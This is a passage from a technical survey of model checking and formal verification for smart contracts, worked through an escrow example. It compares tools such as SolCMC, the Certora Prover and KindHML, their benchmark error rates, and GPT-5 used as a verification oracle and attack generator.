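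A solver can produce a correct proof for the wrong problem. One solver that Philipp tested ignored the commands that withdraw temporary assumptions, and produced a valid proof that all the assumptions together were contradictory. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof because it was sound for the problem as the solver had read it. A certificate checker therefore has to read the original input itself and confirm that the proof uses only what is stated there.

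## State-space explosion and the methods that contain it

A model checker can give a proof only if its search finishes. One escrow order has six reachable states, but n independent orders can combine them in 6^n ways. At a million states per second, a checker would get through the 60,466,176 combinations for ten orders in a minute, but twenty orders would take about 116 years. Researchers call this growth state-space explosion, and it has several sources:

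| Source | Example in the escrow | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | n orders are open at once | 6^n states |
| Data | the model includes one unconstrained 256-bit amount | up to 2^256 (about 10^77) times as many states |
| Unbounded users | anyone can open another order | no fixed n to search |
| Loops | one function refunds every order on a list | new states for every pass, without limit if the list can grow |
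| Calls to other contracts | the buyer is itself a contract, and its code calls the escrow again before `refund` has finished | each state must also record the unfinished calls |

### How the cost grows

According to lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, checking an LTL formula φ on a transition system T takes time O(size(T) · exp(|φ|)), which is linear in the size of the state graph and exponential in the length of the formula. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and is at least as hard as any other problem that can. No known method always solves such problems in polynomial time.

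Kuhtz and Finkbeiner show in *Weak Kripke Structures and LTL* that the problem is this hard only if the state graph contains two distinct cycles that can reach each other. The escrow's graph has no such pair, because its flags never go back to false and its only cycles are idle steps. The graph of a token whose owner can keep opening and closing a sale does have one.

CTL checking takes time linear in the size of both the graph and the formula, but the graph can be exponentially larger than the program that generates it. If the input is a compact description, such as a Petri net with a limit on the tokens in each place, CTL checking is PSPACE-complete too.

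### Where no algorithm always works

Without a limit on memory, the problem can become undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every instance correctly. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (2014) notes that even for a single program with loops, every non-trivial question about its behaviour is undecidable. This result doesn't strictly apply to a deployed contract, which stores 256-bit numbers in a finite number of slots. An exhaustive search of its states would eventually end, but it would take far too long to be useful. Undecidability matters for models that allow unbounded numbers or any number of users, which are the models a developer would like to check.

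According to *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024), Apt and Kozen proved that checking a system for every number of processes is undecidable in general, even if each process has finitely many states. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* explains that this is because N processes in a row can act as N cells on the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A computation that succeeds uses only finitely many cells, so a checker that could tell whether some number of processes reaches a given state could also tell whether any given computation succeeds, which is impossible.

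This construction needs processes that can identify their neighbours. The problem can become decidable again if all processes run the same code and communicate only in restricted ways. Some proofs then establish a cut-off, a small number of processes for which a successful check covers every larger number.

A small change to a model can make a decidable question undecidable. In *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data*, Abdulla, Atig and colleagues (2026) studied systems with any number of identical programs that copy and compare values from an infinite range. Deciding whether one of these programs can reach a given line of code is PSPACE-complete. If every newly generated value must be unique, as order numbers usually are, the question becomes undecidable, even with only two shared variables and two private variables per program. Unique values let the programs elect a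 leader and form a chain that works as a queue, and a machine with an unlimited queue can carry out any computation. The question is decidable again if there is only one shared variable, or only one private variable per program.

Timers can cause undecidability even without data. In *Decidability Problems for Micro-Stipula*, Delzanno, Laneve and colleagues (2025) analysed a small language for legal contracts, with named states, functions that the parties call, and events that these functions schedule. They proved that no algorithm can tell, for every contract, whether a clause can never run, because the pending copies of an event can serve as a counter, and two counters are enough to simulate any program. The question becomes decidable if every event is due immediately and no event starts in the same state as a function.

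Whether a Petri net with no limit on tokens can reach a given marking is decidable, but *Deciding Serializability in Network Systems* (2026) notes that the problem is Ackermann-complete, so the worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. If the tokens also carry data, such as customer names, nobody knows whether the question is decidable. *Integer Reachability in Data VASS* (Guttenberg, Kamiński and Lasota, 2026) settles an easier version in which token counts may drop below zero. That version allows more runs than the real net does, so a marking that is unreachable in it is also unreachable in the real net.

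### Business processes with data

Business process models have the same problem once they include data. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015) observes that good tools exist for processes and for data separately, but that combining processes with data produces infinitely many states. Early work made verification decidable only under severe restrictions. *Verification of Hierarchical Artifact Systems* (2016) lists some, including one that drops every precondition, which would remove all of the escrow's rules.

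Later restrictions are milder. Under state-boundedness, no state may contain more than a fixed number of data values. *Verification of Data-aware Business Processes in the Presence of Ontologies* (2016) contrasts this with the stricter run-boundedness, which limits the values in a whole execution. *Solving reachability problems on data-aware workflows* (2019) describes a similar limit on the objects in each state that still allows infinitely many values over a run. A shop that handles at most 50 open orders and deletes the finished ones could meet the milder condition. The escrow doesn't, because it keeps every order's flags forever.

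*Linear-Time Verification of Data-Aware Processes Modulo Theories via Covers and Automata* (2023) proves that verification is decidable for processes that calculate, provided they have "k-bounded lookback", which requires current values to depend on at most k earlier steps. An order process with a discount can meet this condition, but a running balance does not, because it depends on every payment made.

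*Verifiable UML Artifact-Centric Business Process Models (Extended Version)* (2014) gives four conditions in terms closer to a business analyst's diagram, for processes built around records such as orders:

- Each record is linked to a bounded number of objects.
- Two records share only objects that neither of them changes.
- The conditions on an operation refer only to data that can be reached from the record it works on.
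- No condition follows a link between two classes of objects in both directions.

Relaxing any one of these conditions makes verification undecidable. The escrow breaks the second one once the model includes money, because all orders draw on one balance.

Another approach restricts the properties as well as the process. *Formal Modeling and SMT-Based Parameterized Verification of Data-Aware BPMN (Extended Version)* (2019) adds a read-only catalogue and an editable database to BPMN, and checks only safety properties.

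These results still allow a proof for a particular contract. The inductive invariant for R3, for example, covers any number of escrow orders. But a fully automatic tool for unrestricted models will sometimes run forever or stop without an answer.

### Reductions that keep the verdict exact

Several methods shrink the search without weakening its result. For ten orders of the correct escrow, ignoring amounts, they have to store:

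| Method | Size for ten orders |
|---|---|
| Plain search | 60,466,176 states |
| Partial-order reduction | 147,621 states |
| Symmetry reduction | 3,003 states |
| Binary decision diagram | 60 nodes |

A binary decision diagram (BDD) describes a set of states as a graph of yes-or-no questions about the flags. Each path ends in "in the set" or "not in the set", and paths share nodes where their remaining questions and outcomes are the same. For one escrow order, six nodes are enough if the questions follow the sequence `paid`, `shipped`, `refunded`, `released`. Ten orders need ten such diagrams joined end to end. The checker computes the successors of a whole set in one operation, so it never lists the 60 million states.

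BDDs work well when the set of states has a regular structure and the variables are tested in a good sequence. If the diagram tests all ten `paid` flags, then all ten `shipped` flags and then the rest, it must record whether each order is unpaid, paid or shipped, which takes at least 3^10 = 59,049 nodes. For some operations, such as multiplying two amounts, no sequence keeps the diagram small. The verdict is still exact, but the checker may run out of memory.

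*Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) reports how current tools performed on 1,953 Petri nets with 16 GB of memory and 30 or 60 minutes per run. The decision-diagram tool tedd computed 70% (5,490 of 7,812) of the values that describe complete state spaces, such as the number of states. A checker can often answer a particular question without building the whole space. Tapaal answered 96% of the reachability formulas, 93% of the LTL formulas and 74% of the CTL formulas. The contest had 218,736 new formulas, most of which must have come from a generator, so these rates are weak evidence of how the tools would perform on rules that analysts write. Entrants also combine methods, and in 2025 they reported using decision diagrams, partial-order reduction, logical solvers and random walks, among others (Model Checking Contest, 2025).

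Partial-order reduction avoids exploring different sequences of the same steps when the sequence makes no difference. If one customer pays and another ships, both sequences lead to the same state, so the checker needs to explore only one. For the escrow, it can follow the first order to its end, then the second, and so on. Each order still passes through all six of its states, so the search would find any violation of R3.

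The method has to keep every ordering that the property can distinguish. Tools therefore usually exclude the LTL operator X ("next"), since reordering unrelated steps changes which step comes next. The method also removes fewer orderings when steps interact. In the model with the shared balance, one order's payment can fund another order's payout, so the order of those two calls can matter.

Beyer and Strejček (2026) report results from a yearly competition for software verifiers in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*. A tool earns two points for a correct proof and one for correctly reporting a violation, and loses 32 for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm. On 3,124 tasks with concurrent C programs, UGemCutter, which relies on partial-order reduction, scored 3,189 of 5,656 points. UAutomizer, a more general tool from the same university, scored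 2,986. The tools differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence of how much partial-order reduction helps.

Symmetry reduction treats two system states as equal if swapping orders turns one into the other. The checker then records only how many orders are in each of the six order states. For n orders, this leaves (n+5)!/(n! · 5!) possibilities, or 3,003 for ten orders. For a hundred orders, it leaves about 97 million, compared with 6^100 (about 10^78) without the reduction. The proof stays complete as long as the orders are interchangeable in both the contract and the property. An owner with special rights has to be tracked separately. SmartACE, a tool for smart contracts, applies a related idea to users.

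If orders don't affect each other, the cut-off is one, and checking a single order covers any number of orders. The escrow's orders don't affect each other through their flags, but they do through the money they share. In the faulty contract, a thief's second payout can leave too little to refund an honest customer, so whether that customer's order satisfies R2 depends on other orders.

### Abstraction with refinement

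Abstraction replaces the model with a coarser one that records fewer facts. Suppose a checker records only `released` and `refunded`, and allows any call that these two flags don't rule out. The correct contract then has three states, with neither flag set, only `refunded` set, or only `released` set, and none of them breaks R3. The coarse model allows everything the real contract can do and more, so R3 also holds for the real contract.

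A counterexample in the coarse model may be spurious, because it may use a step that the real contract would refuse. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) therefore tries each counterexample on the detailed model. If it fails there, the tool works out which missing fact was responsible, adds that fact and searches again. On the faulty escrow, this takes three rounds:

| Flags recorded | Counterexample found | Result on the detailed model |
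|---|---|---|
| `released`, `refunded` | `refund`, `confirm` | `refund` reverts because nobody has paid |
| the same and `paid` | `pay`, `refund`, `confirm` | `confirm` reverts because nobody has shipped |
| the same and `shipped` | `pay`, `ship`, `refund`, `confirm` | the contract pays out twice |

The method is most useful for data, because a single fact such as "the balance covers the price" can replace 2^256 possible balances. It works when a few facts explain why the property holds. If the loop stops, its answer is as reliable as a full search's, but it may keep adding facts forever.

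A coarse model of this kind also can't prove that something remains possible. AG EF(released ∨ refunded) could hold in the model but fail in the real contract, because the model might include a payout that the contract doesn't allow.

UAutomizer is built around this loop, and it won the overall C ranking that Beyer and Strejček report. With 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task, it solved 16,550 of 36,402 tasks (45%), with seven false alarms and three wrong proofs. CPAchecker, which combines refinement with many other techniques, solved 21,632 tasks with four false alarms and no wrong proofs. CPAchecker still came second because the ranking gives small categories as much weight as large ones.

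### Searching up to a bound

Bounded model checking looks only for violations within k steps. It writes all executions of that length as one logical formula:

Init(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

A solver then looks for values that make the formula true, and any solution is a counterexample. It treats a 256-bit amount as 256 unknown bits instead of trying each value in turn. The method works well for finding short violations in programs with a lot of data.

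If the formula has no solution, the contract has no violation within k steps, but it could still have one at step k + 1. With k = 3, a bounded checker finds no violation in the faulty escrow, because the double payout takes four calls. Raising the bound to 4 exposes it, but a fault can lie at any depth. If the contract had an `extend` function and the faulty line of `confirm` ran only after 20 extensions, the shortest violation would take 24 calls.

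A bound of k steps is enough for a full proof of a safety property if every reachable state lies within k steps of the start. An escrow order has only four flags to set, so four steps are enough for one order and 40 for ten. The correct contract's furthest states are three calls from the start, but a developer who used three as the bound before knowing that the contract was correct would have missed the double payout.

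A tool can look for such a limit by using the solver to search for a path of k + 1 steps that never repeats a state. If none exists, k is large enough. A tool can also check that no execution of a loop needs more passes than the bound allows. This check can succeed for a loop over a list of at most 20 customers, but it fails if the list can grow without limit. A contract that counts its calls in a 256-bit number has paths of about 2^256 steps without a repeated state, so no practical bound covers it.

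Developers often limit the model in other ways, for example to two customers or to amounts below 256. An exhaustive search of the smaller model can still miss a fault that occurs only with a third customer. BMC-Agent, which checks code function by function, and Specula, which models selected scenarios, also reduce the problem before the search begins.

### Turning a bounded search into a proof

k-induction extends a bounded search to executions of any length. It makes two checks:

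- Base case: no violation occurs within the first k steps.
- Inductive step: wherever the property holds in k successive states, it also holds in the next one.

With k = 1, this is the ordinary inductive invariant check. The property "released → paid" failed that check because of an unreachable state in which only `shipped` is set and `confirm` would succeed. With k = 2, the solver must also find an earlier state that leads there. None exists, because `ship` requires payment, so the property passes without the extra statement the invariant needed. The solver must ignore steps that change nothing, since otherwise the unreachable state could count as its own predecessor.

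A successful k-induction is a complete proof. If the inductive step fails, the tool can increase k or add an invariant. If the inductive step considers only paths without repeated states, the method eventually proves every true safety property of a finite model, but the necessary k may be impractically large.

Constrained Horn clauses turn the search for an invariant into a problem for a specialised solver. Each clause is an "if … then" statement about an unknown relation Inv. For the correct escrow, with p, s, f and r for `paid`, `shipped`, `refunded` and `released`, the clauses are:

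| Clause | Origin |
|---|---|
| Inv(0, 0, 0, 0) | initial state |
| Inv(p, s, f, r) ∧ ¬p → Inv(1, s, f, r) | `pay` |
| Inv(p, s, f, r) ∧ p ∧ ¬s ∧ ¬f → Inv(p, 1, f, r) | `ship` |
| Inv(p, s, f, r) ∧ p ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬f → Inv(p, s, 1, r) | `refund` |
| Inv(p, s, f, r) ∧ s ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬f → Inv(p, s, f, 1) | `confirm` |
| Inv(p, s, f, r) ∧ f ∧ r → false | R3 |

The solver searches for a definition of Inv that makes every clause true, such as "not both refunded and released". In the faulty contract, the `confirm` clause lacks ¬f, so the clauses force Inv to include the initial state and each state along the four-call attack. The last clause then yields a contradiction, and the chain of deductions leading to it is the counterexample.

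Horn clauses suit programs with loops and function calls, because each loop or function can have its own unknown relation. A solution is a complete proof of the property for the program as the clauses describe it. With unbounded integers the problem is undecidable, so the solver may never return a result.

The results page of SV-COMP (2026) allows a rough comparison on 764 C programs with loops, where the maximum score was 1,319:

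| Tool | Main method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CBMC | bounded model checking | 369 |
| ESBMC-kind | k-induction | 731 |
| Korn | Horn clauses | 730 |
| Hornix | Horn clauses | 290 |

Only 209 of the programs contain a violation, so a tool that just found violations could score at most 209. CBMC must therefore have proved at least 80 programs correct, presumably ones whose loops end within its bound. CBMC's entry no longer has an active team, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. The gap between Korn and Hornix shows that the implementation can matter as much as the method.

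### Timeouts

A checker that runs out of time or memory has neither proved the property nor refuted it. This is common even for the best tools. In the SV-COMP category for reachability, which asks whether a program can ever call a given function, CPAchecker scored highest among actively supported tools. It solved 8,053 of 14,375 tasks, gave another 365 correct answers that no independent checker could confirm, and raised two false alarms. That left 5,955 tasks, or 41%, without a usable answer.

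Model checkers rarely gave wrong answers in the Model Checking Contest. Kordon and colleagues found no errors among the 182,819 Tapaal answers they could assess, and three among 183,862 from ITS-Tools. TY, a new tool developed with the help of generative AI, made 147 errors in 45,041 answers.

The order in which a search explores states determines what it has proved if it stops early. A breadth-first search that has completed every level up to depth 12 has shown that no violation lies within 12 steps of the start, just as a bounded checker would. A depth-first search that ran for the same time may have followed one branch for millions of steps and missed a violation four calls from the start. Most timeout messages don't distinguish these cases, so a developer should treat the property as unchecked unless the tool also reports a completed depth.

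## Temporal verification tools for smart contracts

In the examples so far, a person reduced the escrow contract to four flags. Several tools can build a model directly from the Solidity code and search it with the methods just described. They differ in which rules a developer can write and in how much of Solidity's behaviour they model, so "verified" means different things in different tools.

### From Solidity source to a verdict

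SolCMC is a model checker that comes with the Solidity compiler. To check R3 with it, a developer adds one function to the contract. The escrow serves many orders, so the code looks up each flag by order number:

```solidity
function checkR3(uint id) public view {
    assert(!(released[id] && refunded[id]));
}
```

The function changes no data, so R3 holds if and only if no sequence of calls can make the assertion fail. *Towards benchmarking of Solidity verification tools* (Bartoletti, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2024) describes the remaining steps. SolCMC translates the contract and its assertions into constrained Horn clauses and passes them to a solver, either Z3 or Eldarica. It then reports that the assertion is safe, that a violation happens, or that a violation might happen. The last result means the solver could not determine whether the assertion can fail.

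For the corrected escrow, "not both released and refunded" is already an inductive invariant, so the solver should find a proof easily. For the faulty one it should find the double payout, but the trace needs more than the four calls from the hand-made model. SolCMC also tracks the contract's balance, and a contract that has received only one payment can't pay out twice. Someone has to fund the second payout, for example by paying for another order:

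`pay(1)`, `pay(2)`, `ship(1)`, `refund(1)`, `confirm(1)`, `checkR3(1)`

Horn clauses suit contracts well. *Accurate Smart Contract Verification through Direct Modelling* also translates contracts into Horn clauses, and it reports proofs and bugs in significantly more deployed contracts than comparable public tools could handle.

Writing the rule as a sequence of calls is riskier. Suppose that only the seller can call `refund`, only the buyer can call `confirm`, and the two must have different addresses. To check that `confirm` can't succeed after `refund`, a developer might add a function that calls `refund`, then `confirm`, and then fails an assertion. But both calls come from the same address, so one of them always reverts, SolCMC never reaches the assertion, and a faulty contract would pass. Bartoletti and colleagues found the same problem with a function that no user may call twice in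 a row.

The Certora Prover, a commercial tool that auditors use, keeps the properties to be checked in a separate file. Bartoletti, Crafa and Lipparini (2025), in *Formal verification in Solidity and Move*, distinguish two kinds. An invariant is a condition that must stay true across all the contract's transitions. A rule is a short script that makes calls, with the callers and arguments left open, and then states what must be true. R3 can be written as either. As an invariant, it is the same condition as in the assertion. As a rule, it could require that after anyone's successful `refund(id)`, a `confirm(id)` by any caller reverts.

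The Certora Prover checks whether the constructor establishes an invariant and every function preserves it, which are the initiation and consecution checks for an inductive invariant. Its counterexample for the faulty escrow would therefore be a state in which an order is both shipped and refunded, followed by a single call to `confirm`. It wouldn't show how the contract reached that state, so the developer would have to work out whether the state can occur. For "released → paid", which isn't inductive, the tool would reject even the correct escrow until the developer added "shipped → paid".

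### Rules about order and progress

Assertions and invariants describe states, whereas process rules often describe events. VerX accepts formulas in past-time LTL, whose operators refer to earlier steps. With O for "once", R3 takes this form:

G(confirm → ¬O refund) ∧ G(refund → ¬O confirm)

Whether such a formula holds at a given step depends only on the history up to that step. VerX can therefore check the formula as a reachability question, but it can't express liveness properties such as R2.

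An Ethereum contract may keep data for up to 2^160 users. In *Verifying Solidity Smart Contracts Via Communication Abstraction in SmartACE*, Wesley, Christakis and colleagues call brute-force verification at that scale intractable. SmartACE, another tool for safety properties, replaces the users with a few representative ones. It then turns the developer's annotations into assertions that existing program analysers can check.

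*SmartPulse*, by Stephens, Ferles and colleagues, presents a verifier that can check liveness as well as safety. Its rules are LTL formulas about events such as a function starting, finishing, reverting or sending money. The developer also describes the environment, including the cost of calls and a limit on how often an attacker can call back into the contract. R2 is easy to write in this language, but to prove it, the developer still has to supply the assumption that an available refund eventually happens.

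In *VeriSolid* (Mavridou, Laszka and colleagues, 2019), a developer draws the contract as a state machine, attaches Solidity code to its transitions, and checks the machine before generating the contract from it. The developer writes rules by filling in English templates, which the tool translates into CTL. For a single order, R3 would be "`confirm` cannot happen after `refund`", which becomes AG(refund → AG ¬confirm), plus the same rule with `confirm` and `refund` swapped.

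VeriSolid's models are small. A blind auction had 54 reachable states, or 161 when each Solidity statement counted as its own step. The largest contract had 3,487, and the model checker nuXmv handled it within seconds. The models stay small because VeriSolid drops variables that depend on outside input. If a function tests such a variable, the model allows both outcomes. This can add executions that the contract doesn't have, but it can't invalidate a safety proof.

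Mavridou and colleagues state that a liveness violation in the model is also a violation in the contract. This is correct for a property that requires some state to be reachable. But their liveness template produces formulas such as AG(paid → AF settled), which fails if the model allows even one execution in which the money never moves, including one that the contract doesn't allow. A reported liveness violation may therefore be spurious, and the developer needs to try it on the code.

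### What the buyer can force

A buyer who pays into the escrow wants to be able to recover the money at any time until they confirm receipt, but R2 doesn't guarantee this. Schiffl and Beckert (2024), in *A Practical Notion of Liveness in Smart Contract Applications*, reviewed the published examples of liveness in contracts, including 13 properties from the SmartPulse work. Some of the examples only described what a single function should do. In their view, the rest were about whether someone can make a change happen, since nobody can guarantee that a losing bidder will collect a refund.

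LTL can't state this kind of claim, for the same reason it can't state that release remains possible. Suppose both the buyer and the seller can call `refund` in one escrow, but only the seller can in another. Every execution of the seller-only escrow is also an execution of the shared one, so no LTL formula, even one that names the callers, is true of the shared escrow and false of the seller-only one. Yet only the shared escrow lets the buyer recover the money without the seller's help. The CTL formula AG EF(released ∨ refunded) doesn't distinguish them either, because in both escrows someone can always release or refund the money.

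*Solvent* calls the missing property liquidity, which means that certain users can always reach a desired result by performing at most m actions. It illustrates the difference from liveness with a bank that lets customers withdraw only after a million visits. If visits never stop, every customer eventually gets their money, so the liveness property holds, but no customer can get it back in three steps.

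The Certora Prover's language can't quite express liquidity, which requires that in every reachable state, some withdrawal can succeed. Bartoletti, Fioravanti and colleagues tried it on a contract whose owner can freeze all withdrawals. The `satisfy` command checks whether a withdrawal succeeds in at least one case, and this check passed because the tool could choose a state in which the owner hadn't frozen anything. The `assert` command checks whether every withdrawal succeeds, and this check failed because someone might request more than the contract holds.

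Schiffl and Beckert solve part of the problem by adding a predicate to LTL for "this user could now call this function successfully". The buyer's wish then becomes an ordinary safety property:

G(paid ∧ ¬released ∧ ¬refunded → enabled[buyer](refund))

This works for the escrow because the developer knows `refund` is the right function. *Solvent* and KindHML can search for the function and its arguments themselves.

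In *Solvent*'s crowdfunding example, donors should be able to withdraw if the campaign misses its target. The withdrawal function checks that the contract's balance is below the target, but money can enter a contract without any of its functions running. Any address can receive block rewards or the remaining money of a contract that destroys itself. *Solvent* found a three-step counterexample: someone sets up a campaign with a target of 2, a donor gives 1, and an attacker forces in 1 more by destroying another contract. The balance now equals the target, so the donor can't withdraw. The campaign never officially reached its target, so the owner can't withdraw either, and the money stays frozen. Checking the flag `target_reached` instead of the balance lets the donor withdraw.

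*Solvent* is better at finding violations than at ruling them out. In one benchmark contract, an escrow with an arbiter, it found within about a second that money could get stuck after three transactions. For the property that the buyer or the seller can withdraw the deposit, it found no violation in traces of up to 16 transactions with one solver and 41 with the other. It then ran out of time, so these bounded results don't rule out a violation in a longer trace.

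Bartoletti, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *KindHML*, aim at full proofs of a wider class of properties. In their logic, ⟨transaction⟩ φ means that φ holds after the transaction, and old(e) is the value of e before it. The buyer's guarantee can be written as:

paid ∧ ¬released ∧ ¬refunded → ∃f ∃x ⟨buyer : Escrow.f(x) $0⟩ balance(buyer) = old(balance(buyer)) + price

The formula requires that, for any unsettled order, the buyer can call some function f with some arguments x, without sending money, and get the price back. KindHML translates the contract and the formula into the input language of Kind 2, a general model checker, which looks for a reachable state where the formula is false. Kind 2 runs bounded model checking, k-induction and other methods in parallel.

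The logic allows "for all" and "there exists" to alternate freely, so it can also describe front-running, in which an attacker sees a pending transaction and gets another one processed first. One test contract is a bet that pays out if an exchange rate is above 100. The party that supplies the rate can lower it just before the player calls `win`, which makes the player's call revert.

Bartoletti and colleagues report 31 checks on variants of three small contracts, and every verdict was right. Each of the ten counterexamples took less than half a second to find, while each of the 21 proofs took between 0.3 seconds and 11 minutes.

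These proofs cover only a fixed number of users, because the translation gives every address its own variable. Extending the result to any number of users would need a separate argument. Proofs of two-step properties also assume that nobody acts between the steps. One of the 21 proofs shows that a vault's contents can always leave in two transactions, a withdrawal request and its completion, but the vault's purpose is to let the holder of a recovery key cancel the request before it completes. The escrow's buyer avoids this problem because a refund takes only one call, `refund`, which still works if the seller calls `ship` first.

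The tools compare as follows on the escrow's rules:

| Tool | Form of the rules | R3 (safety) | R2 (liveness) | The buyer can recover the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolCMC | assertions | yes | no | no |
| SmartACE | annotations | yes | no | no |
| VerX | past-time LTL | yes | no | no |
| Certora Prover | invariants, rules | yes | only within a fixed number of calls | only if the developer names the call |
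| SmartPulse | LTL with fairness | yes | yes | no |
| VeriSolid | CTL | yes | yes, originally without fairness | only that someone can |
| *Solvent* | liquidity properties | not its purpose | no | yes, mostly up to a bound |
| KindHML | logic of transactions | yes | no | yes, for a fixed set of users |

### Wrong verdicts

A tool that accepts a rule may still give the wrong answer. Bartoletti, Fioravanti and colleagues built a benchmark of 323 tasks, each pairing a contract with a property, and worked out the right answers by hand. Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu (*LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity*, 2025) later assembled a larger set and tested the tools on a sample of 667 tasks.

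| Benchmark and tool | Tasks it can express | Verified, correctly | Verified, wrongly | Violation reported, correctly | Violation reported, wrongly | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Certora Prover | 263 of 323 | 97 | 7 | 94 | 65 | 0 |
| 2024, SolCMC with Z3 | 170 of 323 | 86 | 2 | 49 | 11 | 22 |
| 2024, SolCMC with Eldarica | 170 of 323 | 88 | 7 | 54 | 16 | 5 |
| 2025, Certora Prover | 494 of 667 | 196 | 58 | 179 | 56 | 5 |
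| 2025, SolCMC | 254 of 667 | 72 | 14 | 95 | 25 | 48 |

These tools can therefore report that a property holds when it does not. In the 2024 benchmark, 2% to 7% of a tool's reports that a property held were wrong. In the newer benchmark, the rate was 23% for the Certora Prover and 16% for SolCMC. The researchers wrote many of the newer benchmark's properties to depend on unusual Solidity behavior, so its rates are probably higher than an ordinary project would see. The 2024 tests used tool versions from early that year, and later releases may have fixed some faults.

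Most of the known causes are simplifications that keep the search manageable.

When a contract sends money to another contract, the recipient's code can call back before the original function has finished, which programmers call reentrancy. In one 2024 test, the property was that a function's call to an outside address leaves a stored number unchanged. The outside code could change the number by calling a public function, but the Certora Prover did not account for this and verified the property.

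Reentrancy can break R3 too. Suppose `refund` sends the money with a low-level call, which lets the recipient run code, and sets `refunded` only afterwards. A buyer's contract could then call `confirm` during its own refund. Because `refunded` is still false, `confirm` succeeds even with every `require` line in place, and both flags end up true. *Solvent* and KindHML leave reentrancy out of their models, so they would miss this. VeriSolid prevents it by putting the generated contract into a temporary state in which no function can run.

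The Certora Prover checks an invariant after each of the contract's functions, so it misses money that arrives without a function call. It verified that a contract with no functions that accept payments always keeps its initial balance, which is false for the same reason that the crowdfunding contract failed. SolCMC made a similar mistake on a contract with a reentrancy guard, apparently because it treated the guard as preventing outside calls from affecting the balance. This problem doesn't affect R3 because R3 refers only to flags.

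Ethereum measures computation in units of gas, and a call that runs out of gas reverts. Neither SolCMC nor the Certora Prover models gas. Like a failed transfer, running out of gas can't violate R3, but it can make a call fail even though either tool has proved that it succeeds. This could happen if one function refunds every customer on a list that has grown too long.

**Arithmetic.** Multiplying and dividing unknown amounts mainly keeps the tools from reaching a verdict. SolCMC could express 44% of the tasks for a contract that splits payments in proportion to shares, but it returned verdicts on only 18%.

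False alarms come mainly from the opposite kind of simplification, which allows too much behaviour. Both tools treat the code of a called contract as unknown, even when that code is available. In one example, a contract stores a number that can only be 0 or 1, and a second contract asserts that the number is at most 1. Both tools reported a possible violation. SolCMC has an option to trust the called code, but one check of this short example with that option took about eight minutes. The Certora Prover's analysis also includes starting states that the contract can never reach, and sometimes allows the contract to call itself when the code contains no such call.

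A different contract language would remove some of these problems. In Solidity, the escrow's flags only record who should get the money, and that record can be wrong. In Move, a newer language, money is an object that a program can pass on but can't copy. Bartoletti, Crafa and Lipparini compared a bank contract in both languages. The bank must hold enough to cover all its customers' credits, and in Move this is automatically true because the credits are the coins themselves. The same rule is hard to prove in Solidity because it involves a sum over an unlimited number of users. If each escrow order held its own coins in Move, a refund would remove them, and a later `confirm` would have nothing left to send.

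### Language models as checkers

Developers can also ask an LLM whether a contract obeys a rule. Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu did this with their 667 tasks, which came from five types of contract, including a bank, a vault and a lending protocol. In each prompt, they gave the model a contract and a property in plain English, and asked for a verdict, an explanation and, for a violation, the transactions that cause it. GPT-5 was right on 92% of the tasks and GPT-4 on 63%. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so current models would probably do better.

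On the 494 tasks that the Certora Prover could express, GPT-5 judged 262 properties true and was wrong about 24 (9%). The Certora Prover's rate was 23%. GPT-5 did about as well on properties that neither tool's language can express. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5, because the researchers worded the English properties very carefully, while the tools' results depend on how well people wrote the formal versions.

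Checking a property with both an LLM and a formal tool is safer than using only one, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they share some causes of failure. When GPT-5 wrongly called a property true, the usual causes were low-level calls, money from self-destructing contracts, and numbers that overflow their storage. The first two also cause failures in the formal tools.

Bartoletti and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the properties from two professional audits that had used the Certora Prover. In 12 cases, GPT-5's answer differed from the audit result because the English description of the property didn't match the formal rule, and GPT-5's answer was correct for the English description. In six more cases, the auditors had checked a version of the contract with one kind of external call disabled, a change left out of the report. GPT-5 missed three real violations and made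 four mistakes with numbers in scientific notation.

A wrong "violated" is easy to expose by running the proposed attack. Bartoletti and Lipparini (2026), in *Neuroforger*, built a tool around this idea. The developer writes a test in Solidity with blanks for contracts, transactions and values. For R3, the test would leave the transactions blank and end like this:

```solidity
abstract transaction[] txs;
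assert(escrow.released(1) && escrow.refunded(1));
```

The assertion describes the violation, so the test passes only if the attack works. GPT-5 either fills in the blanks or returns a judgment that no attack exists. The tool runs the completed test on a simulated blockchain. If the test fails, the tool sends the error back to GPT-5 for another try, up to three times.

Bartoletti and Lipparini tried this on 110 tasks with variants of the bank contract. One property was that a withdrawal leaves every other customer's credit unchanged. The Certora Prover had verified it, but it is false. GPT-5 wrote an attacking contract that passes the money to a second contract as soon as it receives its withdrawal. The second contract immediately deposits the money in the bank, which changes the second contract's credit.

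*Neuroforger* found working attacks for 48 of the 52 false properties and raised no false alarms on the 57 true ones. These counts exclude one task whose only attack would need about 2^256 calls. The test environment can do things no user can, such as setting an account's balance to any figure, so the LLM's entries in the blanks have to be checked to make sure they are of the permitted kind. In this version of the tool, a person did that by hand.

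If *Neuroforger* finds no attack, it returns "true?", with a question mark because it has proved nothing. Four of its 61 "true?" results were wrong. It also can't handle liquidity, because showing that a buyer's money is stuck requires ruling out every call the buyer could make, which a single run can't do.

People wrote all the contracts in these benchmarks and then altered them by hand, so the results don't show how often LLM-written contracts break temporal rules. Measuring that directly would mean running a model checker on a large set of generated contracts, with rules for each process. The thousands of versions that Delvecchio and colleagues generated from 250 Ethereum contracts would be a natural place to start, and their DCR graphs could suggest rules. But someone would have to review those rules first, since many of the exclusions in the graphs, the same kind of rule as R3, were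 wrong.

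## Building checkable models from existing code

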